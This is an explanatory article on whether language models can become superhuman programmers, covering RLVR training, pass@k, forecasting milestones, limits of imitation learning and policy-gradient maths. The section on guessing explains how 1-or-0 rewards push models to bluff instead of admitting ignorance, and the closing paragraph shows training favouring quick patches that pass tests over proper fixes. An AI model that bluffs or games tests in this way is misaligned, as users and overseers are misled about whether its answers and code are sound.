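# Can language models become superhuman programmers, and can reinforcement learning take them beyond imitating people?

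## Language models, reinforcement learning and what counts as a superhuman coder

Language models first learned to write computer programs by predicting text that people had written. Developers now train them further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when the result is correct. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether reinforcement learning can produce a programmer better than the best human, and about whether it adds new abilities or only makes those learned from human text more reliable.

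### From predicting text to running programs

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token, a word or part of one, that might come next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave one such model, OpenAI's Codex, the opening of a Python function named `incr_list`, with a comment asking for a list in which every element is larger by 1. Codex finished the function with a single line:

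`return [i + 1 for i in l]`

The model wrote that line one token, or piece of text, at a time. After `return [i +`, the most likely continuation is `1`, because the comment specifies it; `2` or `10` is possible but unlikely. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which then gives probabilities for the next token.

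Training works the same way on text that already exists. The model guesses the next token in a file, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the token the file's author typed more probable. Codex was trained on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, the code-sharing site. This training never involved running a program, so where an author had made a mistake, the model learned to predict the mistake.

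A model with only this training is a base model. It continues documents, so it doesn't necessarily do what someone asks. Given a question, it may produce a second question, as on an exam paper. Turning a base model into a product takes more stages of training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a full set of eight, which the team at Amazon applied to a public base model with 106 billion parameters.

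The first stage is imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what a demonstrator did, with no reward for the result. The Amazon model learned to answer requests by predicting the assistant's side of about nine million sample exchanges. Many of the answers in those public datasets came from other language models, including some that had already learned by trial and error through reinforcement learning, so the model was not imitating only people. After this stage alone, it solved 91% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

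The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the coding stage that Chang and colleagues ran, the model made 64 separate complete attempts, called rollouts, at each programming problem. A program extracted the code from each answer, ran it in a sealed environment against up to 50 tests, and scored the attempt 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training then changed the model's parameters so that it would write more like its successful attempts and less like its failures. If all 64 attempts passed or all 64 failed, there was nothing to compare, so the model learned nothing from that problem. No one showed the model a correct solution during this stage, though the team had checked beforehand that another, already trained model could solve each problem at least once.

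RLVR also produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI skipped the imitation stage because it thought a model trained to copy human reasoning could do no better than its examples. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its working in the proper place. Accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. As training went on, the model wrote longer working and began to check itself and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The result shows that nobody needs to supply examples of long reasoning at this stage, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was new, because the base model had already learned from human writing. The model's output also mixed languages and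 was hard to read, so the company restored some imitation learning for the version meant for users.

An agent is a model that can act on a computer as well as write. The one in *Rufus-Air* had a single tool, which ran any command the model typed and returned the output, the error messages and a code for success or failure. This let the model look through files, edit them, run the tests, read what had gone wrong and try again, for tens or hundreds of commands per task. The reward was still a single 1 or 0 at the end. Because each reward required a whole session of work, training took a lot of computing, and the team stopped when its computing budget ran out. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, rose only from 65.6% to 67.8%, and fell back to 65.6% after two later stages.

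Training methods have changed since 2023, so arguments from that year about what language models cannot do were mostly about models trained differently. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) gives training on human preferences as the main focus of 2022 and RLVR as that of 2025, with pretraining on text still the foundation for both. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of 2025 and said it took up computing power meant for pretraining, so that models stayed about the same size but had much longer reinforcement learning runs.

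### Counting attempts: pass@k

Models answer partly at random, so the same model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1% but its pass@256 is about 92%, because the chance that all 256 attempts fail is 0.99^256, or about 8%.

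In practice nobody knows the chance per attempt and it has to come from a sample. Making k attempts and looking for a success gives a very noisy answer. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the c that pass the tests, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose that one attempt in ten passes and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, and 126 of them miss the correct one, so pass@5 is 50%. The tempting shortcut, treating the observed 10% as the true chance and computing 1 − 0.9⁵, gives 41%, and on average the shortcut comes out too low. Averaging the formula over all problems in a test gives the score. It also saves work, because one batch serves for several values of k: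 in an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 successes in 200 attempts give a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of about 94%.

A pass@k score depends on how randomly the model picks tokens. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 from a setting with little randomness and the best pass@100 from a much more random one, which made the attempts more varied. Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt is right. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of their problems on one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers could use the tests to pick the best of a hundred. When they instead picked the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability, without using the tests, the figure was 44.5%. A programmer could have had most of the benefit of the extra attempts only with a good set of tests.

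Much of the argument about reinforcement learning depends on this measure. Sharpening means making answers that the base model could already produce more likely, without adding new ones, so it should raise pass@1 a lot and pass@k at large k hardly at all. The coding stage in *Rufus-Air* partly fits this pattern. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style problems, pass@1 rose from 68.6% to 75.9% and pass@8 from 85.1% to 87.4%. But pass@8 started higher and had less room to rise. The difference is much smaller when measured by the share of failures removed, which was about 23% at one attempt and about 15% at eight. Eight attempts are also few, since a problem that the model solves 1% of the time will look unsolved in more than nine cases out of ten. And the model had already been through imitation and reinforcement learning before this stage, so the comparison can't show what the base model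 could do.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

People use "superhuman coding" to mean several achievements that may not arrive together. The narrowest is winning programming contests. Contest problems are short and self-contained, and hidden tests quickly show whether a solution works. RLVR uses nearly the same format, and some of its training problems come directly from contests. About 30% of the 29,405 problems in the *Rufus-Air* coding stage came from a single contest site, Codeforces. Models are therefore likely to succeed at contests early, but winning is by itself weak evidence that a model can do an engineer's job.

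In a broader sense, a superhuman programmer can do everything the best engineer does. The usual reference for this meaning is the superhuman coder (SC), a milestone from *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of how AI might develop. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it for an AI company. With 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must on average finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. This compares the time taken to finish a task, not the speed of typing or "thinking". The tasks include those in any of the researchers' specialities, but not choosing which experiments to run, which is left to people.

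For a company with 100 engineers, this means 3,000 agents, each of which does an eight-hour job in 16 minutes. Together they would do 900 times the work of 100 copies of the company's best engineer. The definition therefore covers cost as well as skill. A system that wrote better code than anyone alive would still fall short if it cost too much to run in such numbers, so someone who doubts that an SC is near may doubt only that it will be cheap enough.

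It also requires much more skill than automatically scored tests measure. Lifland and Jurkovic start from an AI that has mastered RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which human experts worked for up to eight hours, and list what would still be missing. The AI would have to change more than 20,000 lines in a codebase of up to 500,000, then do such work from a vague description with no tests supplied, and then handle several projects that depend on each other. Dan Schwarz of the forecasting company FutureSearch writes in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* that his group disagrees with them most about the missing feedback. He points out that reinforcement learning gets its signal from human raters, from models that imitate raters or from things like tests, and that if a task takes a person six months, it is hard to see how anyone could build and check the training material for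 it much faster. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that closing this gap would take a few months of progress, while FutureSearch estimated about a year and a half. This seems the right place to disagree, because RLVR needs checkable results, which much engineering work lacks.

The third meaning is that human engineers have become dispensable. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since switched to a milestone of this sort, the Automated Coder (AC). Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A footnote to the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact definition. An AI is an AC if an imaginary company with no human coders, allowed to use 5% of its computing power on AI coders, would progress as fast as one with human coders and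 no AI.

Neither of these is the actual company, where people and AI work together. On the day that company reaches the milestone, dismissing its engineers could still slow it down, perhaps badly, and some engineers might be better than any AI at parts of the work. AI Futures Project describes the SC as "similar but somewhat stronger" in its August 2026 update. The difference in quantity of work is larger than that suggests, because an AC only has to match the unaided staff, while an SC has to do many hundreds of times as much.

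### What belongs to the current paradigm

People disagree about whether the "current paradigm" can produce a machine that programs better than any human, though few doubt that some machine could one day do so. They also define the paradigm differently. It usually includes the transformer (the type of neural network behind nearly all language models), pretraining on text, RLVR, tools such as the command line, and a long working memory in the form of text. This memory consists of what the model has read and written so far in a task, plus any notes it saves to files.

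That last item is a substitute for continual learning, which the models lack. Once training ends, developers freeze the weights, the parameters that hold what the model has learned, and anything it finds out afterwards has to fit in the text it is working from. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Working on a software project for six months changes a person, but it only gives a model with frozen weights longer notes. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that no amount of imitation, RLVR and reading can duplicate continual learning, and quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes as believing that nobody can achieve it by modifying today's post-training.

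But companies do retrain their models, so the strength of the objection about frozen weights depends heavily on whether retraining counts as part of the current paradigm. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks continual learning and the amount of data a model needs are the two most plausible limits of present methods. He also thinks AI might automate most AI research without a fix for either. A company could pool the experience of all its agents, update the weights regularly and quickly build new training tasks for whatever the agents do badly. If the current paradigm includes all of that, the weights are frozen only between updates, and the objection has to be that the updates are too slow or teach too little. If the paradigm is one fixed model with its notes, the objection is much stronger, but no company is limited to using a model that way.

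The same problem arises with training data. Schwarz allows that very large code changes may call for "new training paradigms", such as artificial data showing what a good 20,000-line change looks like. Someone else would count that as part of the existing paradigm. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, goes further and treats new paradigms as the way scaling continues once an old method stops producing gains, so a forecaster could extrapolate through them. That may be sound for predicting dates, but it doesn't help determine whether RLVR in particular can discover things that no person has written down. A superhuman coder that arrived after a change of method would leave that question open.

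## The argument that copying people who already know does not teach finding out

Besides DeepSeek-AI's general worry about copying human reasoning, a more specific reason to distrust human examples is that they mostly come from people who already knew the answer. A programmer who answers a question on a forum has usually met the problem before, and one who hasn't looks it up before replying. Published code is the version that worked, without the false starts, which programmers mostly delete or never write down. A model trained to predict such text gets a lot of practice at stating answers, but the text seldom shows anyone noticing that they don't know something and then finding it out. If the model learns only what the text shows, it will sound like an expert even where an expert would have stopped to check.

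In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a very broad version of the argument. He distinguishes ideas that someone copies from ideas that someone reaches "originarily", as the source of their own grasp of them. A person who reinvents a known theorem has it originarily, even though it isn't new to the world. His example is a child, who in his view works out what a chair is largely unaided and only later attaches the word. He says language models don't learn like this and their training data couldn't teach them to, so "the discovery process isn't trained". A few mathematicians, such as Pólya and Hadamard, wrote about how they think. Nearly all the others tidy up the process or leave it out, and they couldn't describe most of it if they tried, because people drop countless small ideas without ever putting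 them into words.

If the only problem is that authors edit out their false starts, developers could collect text that still includes them. A stronger claim is that most of discovery never becomes conscious, so no collection of human writing will contain it. This claim is very hard to test, and it probably matters less for programming than for mathematics, because programmers do much of their finding out by running commands and reading error messages, which a computer can log.

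### Imitating someone who knows more

The narrower claim, about demonstrators who know things the imitator doesn't, has a precise mathematical form. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, uses the example of a game with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of many games, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time, and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

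Now the model plays the game itself. Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box that the player opens. The model has P(a) = 1/2 for each box, so it picks one at random. Then it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, as evidence of where the prize is:

P(θ = a | a) = 1

It is now certain of finding the prize, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. It arises because θ influenced the expert's choice and had no influence on the model's. Their remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which means an action that carries no information about anything that came before it. Then

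P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

and the predicted chance of a prize is one half, as it should be. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

This removes the false certainty, but the model still doesn't gather information before choosing. It draws a belief at random, acts as an expert with that belief would, and then updates on the result. This strategy, known as Thompson sampling, converges on the expert's behaviour under broad conditions. It works well when mistakes do little harm and show up quickly.

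The delusion also disappears if the model can see everything relevant that the expert saw. Ortega and colleagues point out that observations often contain enough information for this. So the argument is much weaker for contest problems, whose statements include nearly everything relevant, than for changes to a company's old codebase, which may depend on a conversation two years ago that nobody wrote down.

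Leo Gao, in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, applies the same reasoning to language models and to the decision to ask for help. Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning, which just makes the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible. Suppose the human knows more than the model. Then the human asks fewer questions than the model should, and the model copies the human's rate. For everything it fails to ask, it behaves as if it had picked the missing facts at random and then seen them confirmed. This follows from an identity in probability, where h is the hidden information and x is the text:

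P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), summed over all possible h

Sampling x directly gives the same results as first sampling h and then writing what someone who had observed h would write. Nothing in the output shows that h was guessed, so the failure can go unnoticed.

Gao adds that a mismatch also arises when the model knows more than the demonstrator. The model will gather information it doesn't need and then ignore it, so its decision will be as poor as the human's. Differences in skill can cause the same problem, even when both know the same facts. If a model is worse than people at mental arithmetic and copies how often they use a calculator, it will use one too rarely.

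### A command with four flags

Suppose, for example, that a command has four plausible flags (options typed after its name), and only one is right. In the training text, 90% of authors knew the right flag and typed it, while the other 10% checked the manual first. The model has learned how people behave with commands of this sort, but not which flag this command needs.

A perfect imitator checks the manual 10% of the time. The rest of the time it types one of the four flags at random and is wrong three times in four. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%, even though every author in the data got the command right. After typing a flag, it carries on as if the flag were correct, because every unchecked flag in its data was correct.

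Reducing the randomness of the output makes the results worse. Each of the four flags has a probability of 22.5%, more than the 10% for opening the manual, so a model that always takes the most likely option never checks and is wrong 75% of the time. If p is the share of authors who check, checking becomes the most likely option only when p is greater than (1 − p)/4, which means more than one author in five must check.

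Now suppose we reward the model for commands that work. Checking the manual always succeeds, while guessing succeeds one time in four. If training keeps the successful attempts and has the model imitate them, the ratio of checks to guesses quadruples with each round, from 1:9 to 4:9, 16:9 and 64:9. After three rounds the model checks 88% of the time and gets 91% of commands right. It learns to check without being told that it lacks the information. But it must already check occasionally, because a reward can't favour something that never happens, and the calculation assumes no penalty for looking in the manual.

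Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, ran an experiment that works almost exactly like this. They trained small transformers to say whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In one version, a quarter of the training examples worked through the string a bit at a time, and the others gave only the answer. Working through the bits is easy to learn, while jumping straight to the answer is practically impossible. Like the imitator with the flags, the models wrote out the working in a quarter of their attempts and were right, and guessed in the others, for an accuracy of 62.5%. When the researchers always took the most likely token, accuracy stayed at chance even after more than ten million training sequences. It rose above chance only when about a third of the examples showed the working.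 The flag calculation gives the same threshold when there are two possible answers instead of four, because p must then exceed (1 − p)/2.

Then the researchers switched to reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose to 100% after the models had trained on only a handful of sequences. The answers grew from one token to 50. Models that switched too early sometimes learned to write long answers that were still wrong. Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that, for a simpler kind of model, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, so even rare demonstrations can be enough. The task is artificial, and the data contained correct working from the start, so reinforcement learning made the models use a method that imitation had already taught them.

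### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model that doesn't know something can check it or say "I don't know." Models that had been through instruction tuning, the imitation stage that teaches them to answer requests, became notorious for doing neither. The self-delusion is a plausible reason. During pretraining, every passage comes from someone outside the model, so the model can learn about the world from each new detail. If a database engineer writes that everyone in her field uses a certain indexing method, a reader who has never heard of it can infer that it exists and works. A model learns to make such inferences constantly, and when it invents an indexing method in its own answer, it may infer that this method exists and works too.

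Instruction tuning can strengthen the effect, because the sample answers read like the work of an ideal expert who is never confused. In such a text, whatever has been stated so far must be right, so the next sentence is unlikely to take it back. Training examples of honest doubt are also harder to write than ordinary sample answers, because to put "I don't know" in the right places, the writer needs to know what this particular model doesn't know as well as what is true.

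Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false statements to pretraining. They prove that a base model which fits its training text well will produce errors even if the text contains none. Its error rate is roughly at least twice the rate at which the same model would misjudge whether a statement is valid. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, for example, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

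They don't think this is inevitable for finished products, because a system could answer when it has the answer stored and otherwise decline. But most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, the family of bug-fixing tests that includes SWE-bench Verified.

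The 1-or-0 reward in RLVR has the same flaw, which limits what the flag example shows. When a manual is available, the reward favours checking it. Without one, a guess earns 0.25 on average and admitting ignorance earns 0, so training pushes the model to bluff. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.5, a wrong flag loses one point and a guess is worth 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, so the model does better to say that it doesn't know. Rewarding success can teach a model to find out an answer when it has some means of doing so, but developers have to change the scoring to teach it to admit ignorance when it has none.

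### Work that the order of the text conceals

A finished text may also leave out work its author did, even when the reader has all the same facts. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a puzzle that a model fails completely for this reason. Several paths lead outward from a central point. The model gets a shuffled list of all the links, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the route from centre to goal. The easy way is to start at the goal and trace the links back.

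Models trained by next-token prediction didn't learn to search backward from the goal. In training, a model predicts each point on the route with the correct earlier points already in view. From the second point onwards, it can look up which link continues from the last point, without using the goal. Only the first point requires planning, and once the model has learned this lookup, the later points don't help it learn to plan. To get the first point right, it has to discover the whole backward search at once, with no credit for finding part of it. After training on 200,000 examples, models chose the first point at random. With five paths, they were right about one time in five, on puzzles of the same kind they had trained on.

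Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this argument from the more familiar objection that small errors add up. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, it has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. But such a model has learned the task and only slips while carrying it out, so a program that checks its work and backs up could rescue it. In the path puzzle, the model hasn't learned a plan that such a program could rescue.

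The models were able to represent the solution. When the researchers reversed the route, so that the models wrote it from goal to centre, even small models learned the task. Hiding the correct route during training also worked on some of the easier puzzles. Later attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that a method that removed the help of seeing the correct route during training worked only inconsistently. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept ordinary next-token training but inserted later parts of the route into the training text as goals, and its models solved longer puzzles. It seems that next-token prediction can teach planning if the text shows the plan before the decisions that depend on it. Finished text often doesn't show the plan first. In a program, for example, the choice of data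 structure near the top may depend on a difficulty that the programmer met 300 lines further down.

### Text that does record finding out

One reply to this argument is that some text includes people's mistakes and how they corrected them. Debugging logs record repeated failed attempts, and forum threads contain wrong suggestions, reports that they didn't work and sometimes a fix. There is good evidence that models can learn from such records. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) trained models on written-out searches that included mistakes and backtracking, and these models did substantially better than models trained only on the optimal steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for artificial school mathematics problems, where adding errors and their corrections to the pretraining data raised accuracy on one hard set from 78% to 95%. A model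 trained only on correct solutions reached just 80% when it was allowed to retry a step whenever it detected an error.

So imitation can teach finding out when the demonstrations show it being done. But both projects had to create their own data, which fits the complaint that ordinary writing leaves this material out. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) starts from the same complaint, treats web text as a compressed record of someone's thinking, and trains a model to reconstruct the missing steps and learn from them as well as the text.

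In the flag example, the logs and threads correspond to the 10% of authors who open the manual. They can teach the model how to check, but not how often, because the right rate depends on what the model knows, while the rate in the data reflects what the authors knew. This conclusion is weaker than the original argument's but better supported.

A model can also learn from the text it is reading. A base model can use a manual pasted into its prompt, and pretraining gives it plenty of practice in using new information. An agent that types a wrong flag gets an error message, which is real evidence because it comes from outside the model. Learning this way may be most of what a model needs to correct small mistakes. It helps less when a poor design causes problems six months later, or when the model never opens the right file.

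Demski replies to Benson-Tilsen that models already form some ideas for themselves. He cites an experiment in which models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write its code. He says this makes them "a little bit creative, rather than zero creative", and he expects this to improve with size. Benson-Tilsen answers that the models already had the concepts and only attached one to a new label. He may be right about that experiment, but the same could be said of much human programming, where the parts are nearly always familiar and the difficulty is seeing which ones fit.

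### Predictors and imitators

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human ability does not set a ceiling for models trained to predict human text. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Anyone can write such a list by multiplying primes, but to predict it a model has to factorise the products, which for large primes is far beyond any person. A model also has to predict results in scientific papers that the researchers themselves could not foresee, and it has to predict carefully revised paragraphs one token at a time, without the hours their authors had. He also argues that predicting which mistake someone will make takes more understanding than making it.

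Readers of the essay objected that a task with no ceiling doesn't guarantee a model far above human level. Several still accepted the central point, that training on human text keeps rewarding improvement past the ability of the people who wrote it. That seems correct, but it doesn't answer the flag example. A cleverer predictor can work out the factors of a number because they follow from the number, but nothing the model can see determines which of the four flags is right, so it still has to look in the manual.

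A model trained to predict text also won't necessarily write what it could work out. Pretraining brings the model closer to the distribution of text on the internet, which contains no superhuman work. Suppose a base model had somehow solved a famous open problem and was given the opening words "The solution is:". The most accurate continuation would be that nobody has found one, because that is what people write. Presenting the prompt as an excerpt from a 2050 textbook doesn't help much, since text that opens this way today most likely comes from a discussion of prompting or an eccentric forum. For a long time, better prediction also makes the model's output more truthful, but eventually it only improves the model's ability to predict how people go wrong. A model in pretraining also lacks evidence, because many explanations can fit the same text and it cannot run experiments to choose between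 them, as scientists do.

These limits depend on the data. A model that learned to predict a superhuman programmer's writing could become a superhuman programmer, but that writing would have to exist first.

### Beating the players in the data

Imitators can still outperform everyone they imitate. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on records of online chess games, using next-token prediction and no reward. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at about 1500 when their moves were chosen with almost no randomness.

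The models surpassed the players they were trained on by, in effect, averaging their moves. Weak players blunder in different ways, so across thousands of games the good move in a position tends to be the most common one. If a model always plays the most likely move, the result is in effect a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting a model that samples moves at their natural frequency can't beat the best of its sources. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, most of the gain came from a few positions, presumably those where individual players go badly wrong. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less and leave fewer errors to cancel out.

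*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the effect with invented facts. It simulated 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts and made different errors about the rest. A model trained on their writings answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The paper also describes two other ways a model can outdo its sources. It can rely on whichever expert writes most about a subject, or it can combine facts when no single expert knows all of them.

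An imitator of many programmers could therefore become more reliable and much broader than any of them, which is a good part of what people want from a coding assistant. But averaging only works where people have left answers. Most people will have used the right flag for a common command, so a low-randomness model will type it, but with an unfamiliar command the same setting stops the model from ever opening the manual. Chess players can also see the whole board, so the experiment doesn't test imitation of a demonstrator who knows more than the imitator. Zhang and colleagues write that their result gives no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

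## What reinforcement learning could add in principle

The chess models that outplayed the people in their data were trained only to predict people's moves, without using the results of the games. Reinforcement learning uses the results, so it can favour a move that hardly anyone would make. How much this can improve a model depends on how a reward changes the parameters and how often the model already succeeds.

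### How a reward changes a model

Policy gradient methods are the standard way to train language models on rewards. In the simplest one, a model with parameters θ gets a task x and writes a rollout y. A checker gives the rollout a reward R, and the training program changes the parameters by this rule:

θ ← θ + η R ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here πθ(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y when given x. The term that starts with ∇θ is the direction to move the parameters to make that rollout more likely, and η is a small number that sets how far to move them. The update makes the rollout more likely if the reward is 1 and changes nothing if the reward is 0.

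If a program passes its tests, the rule makes every token in the rollout more likely, including wasted steps and errors that the model later corrected. It takes many rollouts for training to favor the useful steps, which appear more often in successes than in failures.

Language-model training usually compares rollouts with each other, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as group relative policy optimisation. The model makes G rollouts at the same task, and an "advantage" takes the place of R for each one:

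A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If eight of 16 rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26, so one rare success changes the parameters much more than one common success does.

*DeepSeekMath* points out that imitation fits the same general formula, with every example given a weight of 1 and the text coming from outside instead of from the model. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own output, which it already predicts as well as possible. If every rollout got the same reward regardless of quality, the average change to the model would therefore be zero, so all the improvement comes from the checker.

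The range of attempts changes during training, though. In one of the paper's experiments, one model was trained on correct answers from its own latest version, and another on correct answers from the original version. They did about equally well at first, but the first model did clearly better later on. So reinforcement learning can do more than pick out the best of what the starting model would have written.

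### When every attempt fails

The advantage formula explains why a group of rollouts that all fail teaches the model nothing: each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. For a task with success chance p, the chance of getting at least one success to learn from is

1 − (1 − p)^G

With p = 0.001 and G = 16, the chance of at least one success is 1.6%. *DAPO* (2025), a training system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in full, makes 16 attempts at each of 512 tasks per round. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the model would learn from only about eight tasks per round. At one in a million, it would succeed about once every 120 rounds.

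DAPO throws out tasks on which all the rollouts passed or all failed, and draws new ones until the batch is full. When its developers added this step, the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 42% to 50%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the hardest tasks are nearly always among those thrown out, so the model trains mostly on problems of middling difficulty. It proposes making more attempts at tasks where success is rare. This is practical if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, but if only one in a billion does, it takes far too many attempts. *POPE* (2026) describes the outcome as a feedback loop in which the model gets better at easy problems and stops learning on hard ones.

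The usual training methods also favour what the model already does. To keep training stable, they stop pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20% in one round of updates. This lets a token at 90% rise to almost 100%, but a token at 1% can only reach 1.2%. DAPO raised this limit to 28% so that unlikely tokens could rise faster.

Developers can also change the tasks or the scoring. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) starts by giving partial credit for each test a program passes, and later rewards only programs that pass them all. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) returned to Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle with a model that never found a correct route. Methods that reward partial progress, encourage variety or assign credit more precisely all failed. When they added easier puzzles to the training set, the model eventually learned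 to solve the hard ones with the same basic algorithm. A model with no chance of success on a hard task can therefore still learn to solve it, because what it learns on easier tasks can raise that chance until it starts earning rewards.

### Long tasks from reliable steps

According to the composition argument, training that looks like ordinary sharpening at each step could enable a model to complete long tasks that were practically out of reach. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole task in 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of attempts. If training raises the success rate at each step to 99%, the model completes the task in 0.99^50, or about 60%, of attempts.

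Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the longest task a model can finish with probability s, when each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln s / ln p

Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes tasks about ten times longer possible:

| Success per step | 50-step task | 500-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
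| 90% | 0.5% | about 1 in 10²³ | 7 steps |
| 99% | 60% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% | 693 steps |

The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to correct. Real models break all three assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in that experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its working. Accuracy per step dropped as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes in a model's context made further mistakes more likely.

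Models that reasoned before answering didn't show this last effect. In a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps without a chain of thought, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning lengthens the tasks models can complete, although R1 could also write down its working. An agent that runs tests can also do better than the formula predicts, because it can notice and correct errors.

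All this assumes that the model can get enough practice on individual steps. A reward at the end of a 50-step task arrives too rarely to be much use at first. If the model succeeds 0.5% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has only about an 8% chance of containing a success. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that dividing the task can solve this problem. Suppose a task has ten blocks and the model gets each right one time in ten. An attempt at the whole task succeeds once in ten billion. But if the checker can confirm the end of each block before the model starts the next, the model needs an average of about ten attempts per block, or 100 in all. It can train on the blocks and then combine what it has learned, so the amount of training needed depends on how often it succeeds at short blocks instead of whole tasks.

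The proof covers machines that follow one fixed rule, where each state depends only on the previous state and the next input. Any stretch of such a computation is a valid shorter task, so the same checker works on it. For problems without this structure, no algorithm can avoid the exponential amount of work. Programming is somewhere between the two. A computer can check a function with its own tests as a separate block, but there may be no way to test how a system is divided into functions until much later.

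Without checks along the way, a poor starting model can also learn the wrong lesson. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a simplified model that already has a set of skills and must learn which one to use at each step. They show that training favours a choice if this ratio is above 1, and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1:

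ρ = P(success | the model makes this choice) / P(success | it makes another)

If the right choice has a clear advantage at every step, the number of rounds the model needs to learn the whole correct sequence grows with the square of the sequence's length. But suppose a model sometimes fixes a bug properly, and handles the changes the fix requires so badly that only 2% of these fixes pass the tests, while 10% of its quick patches pass. Then ρ for the proper fix is 0.2, and training teaches the model to stop trying proper fixes before it has got good at them.

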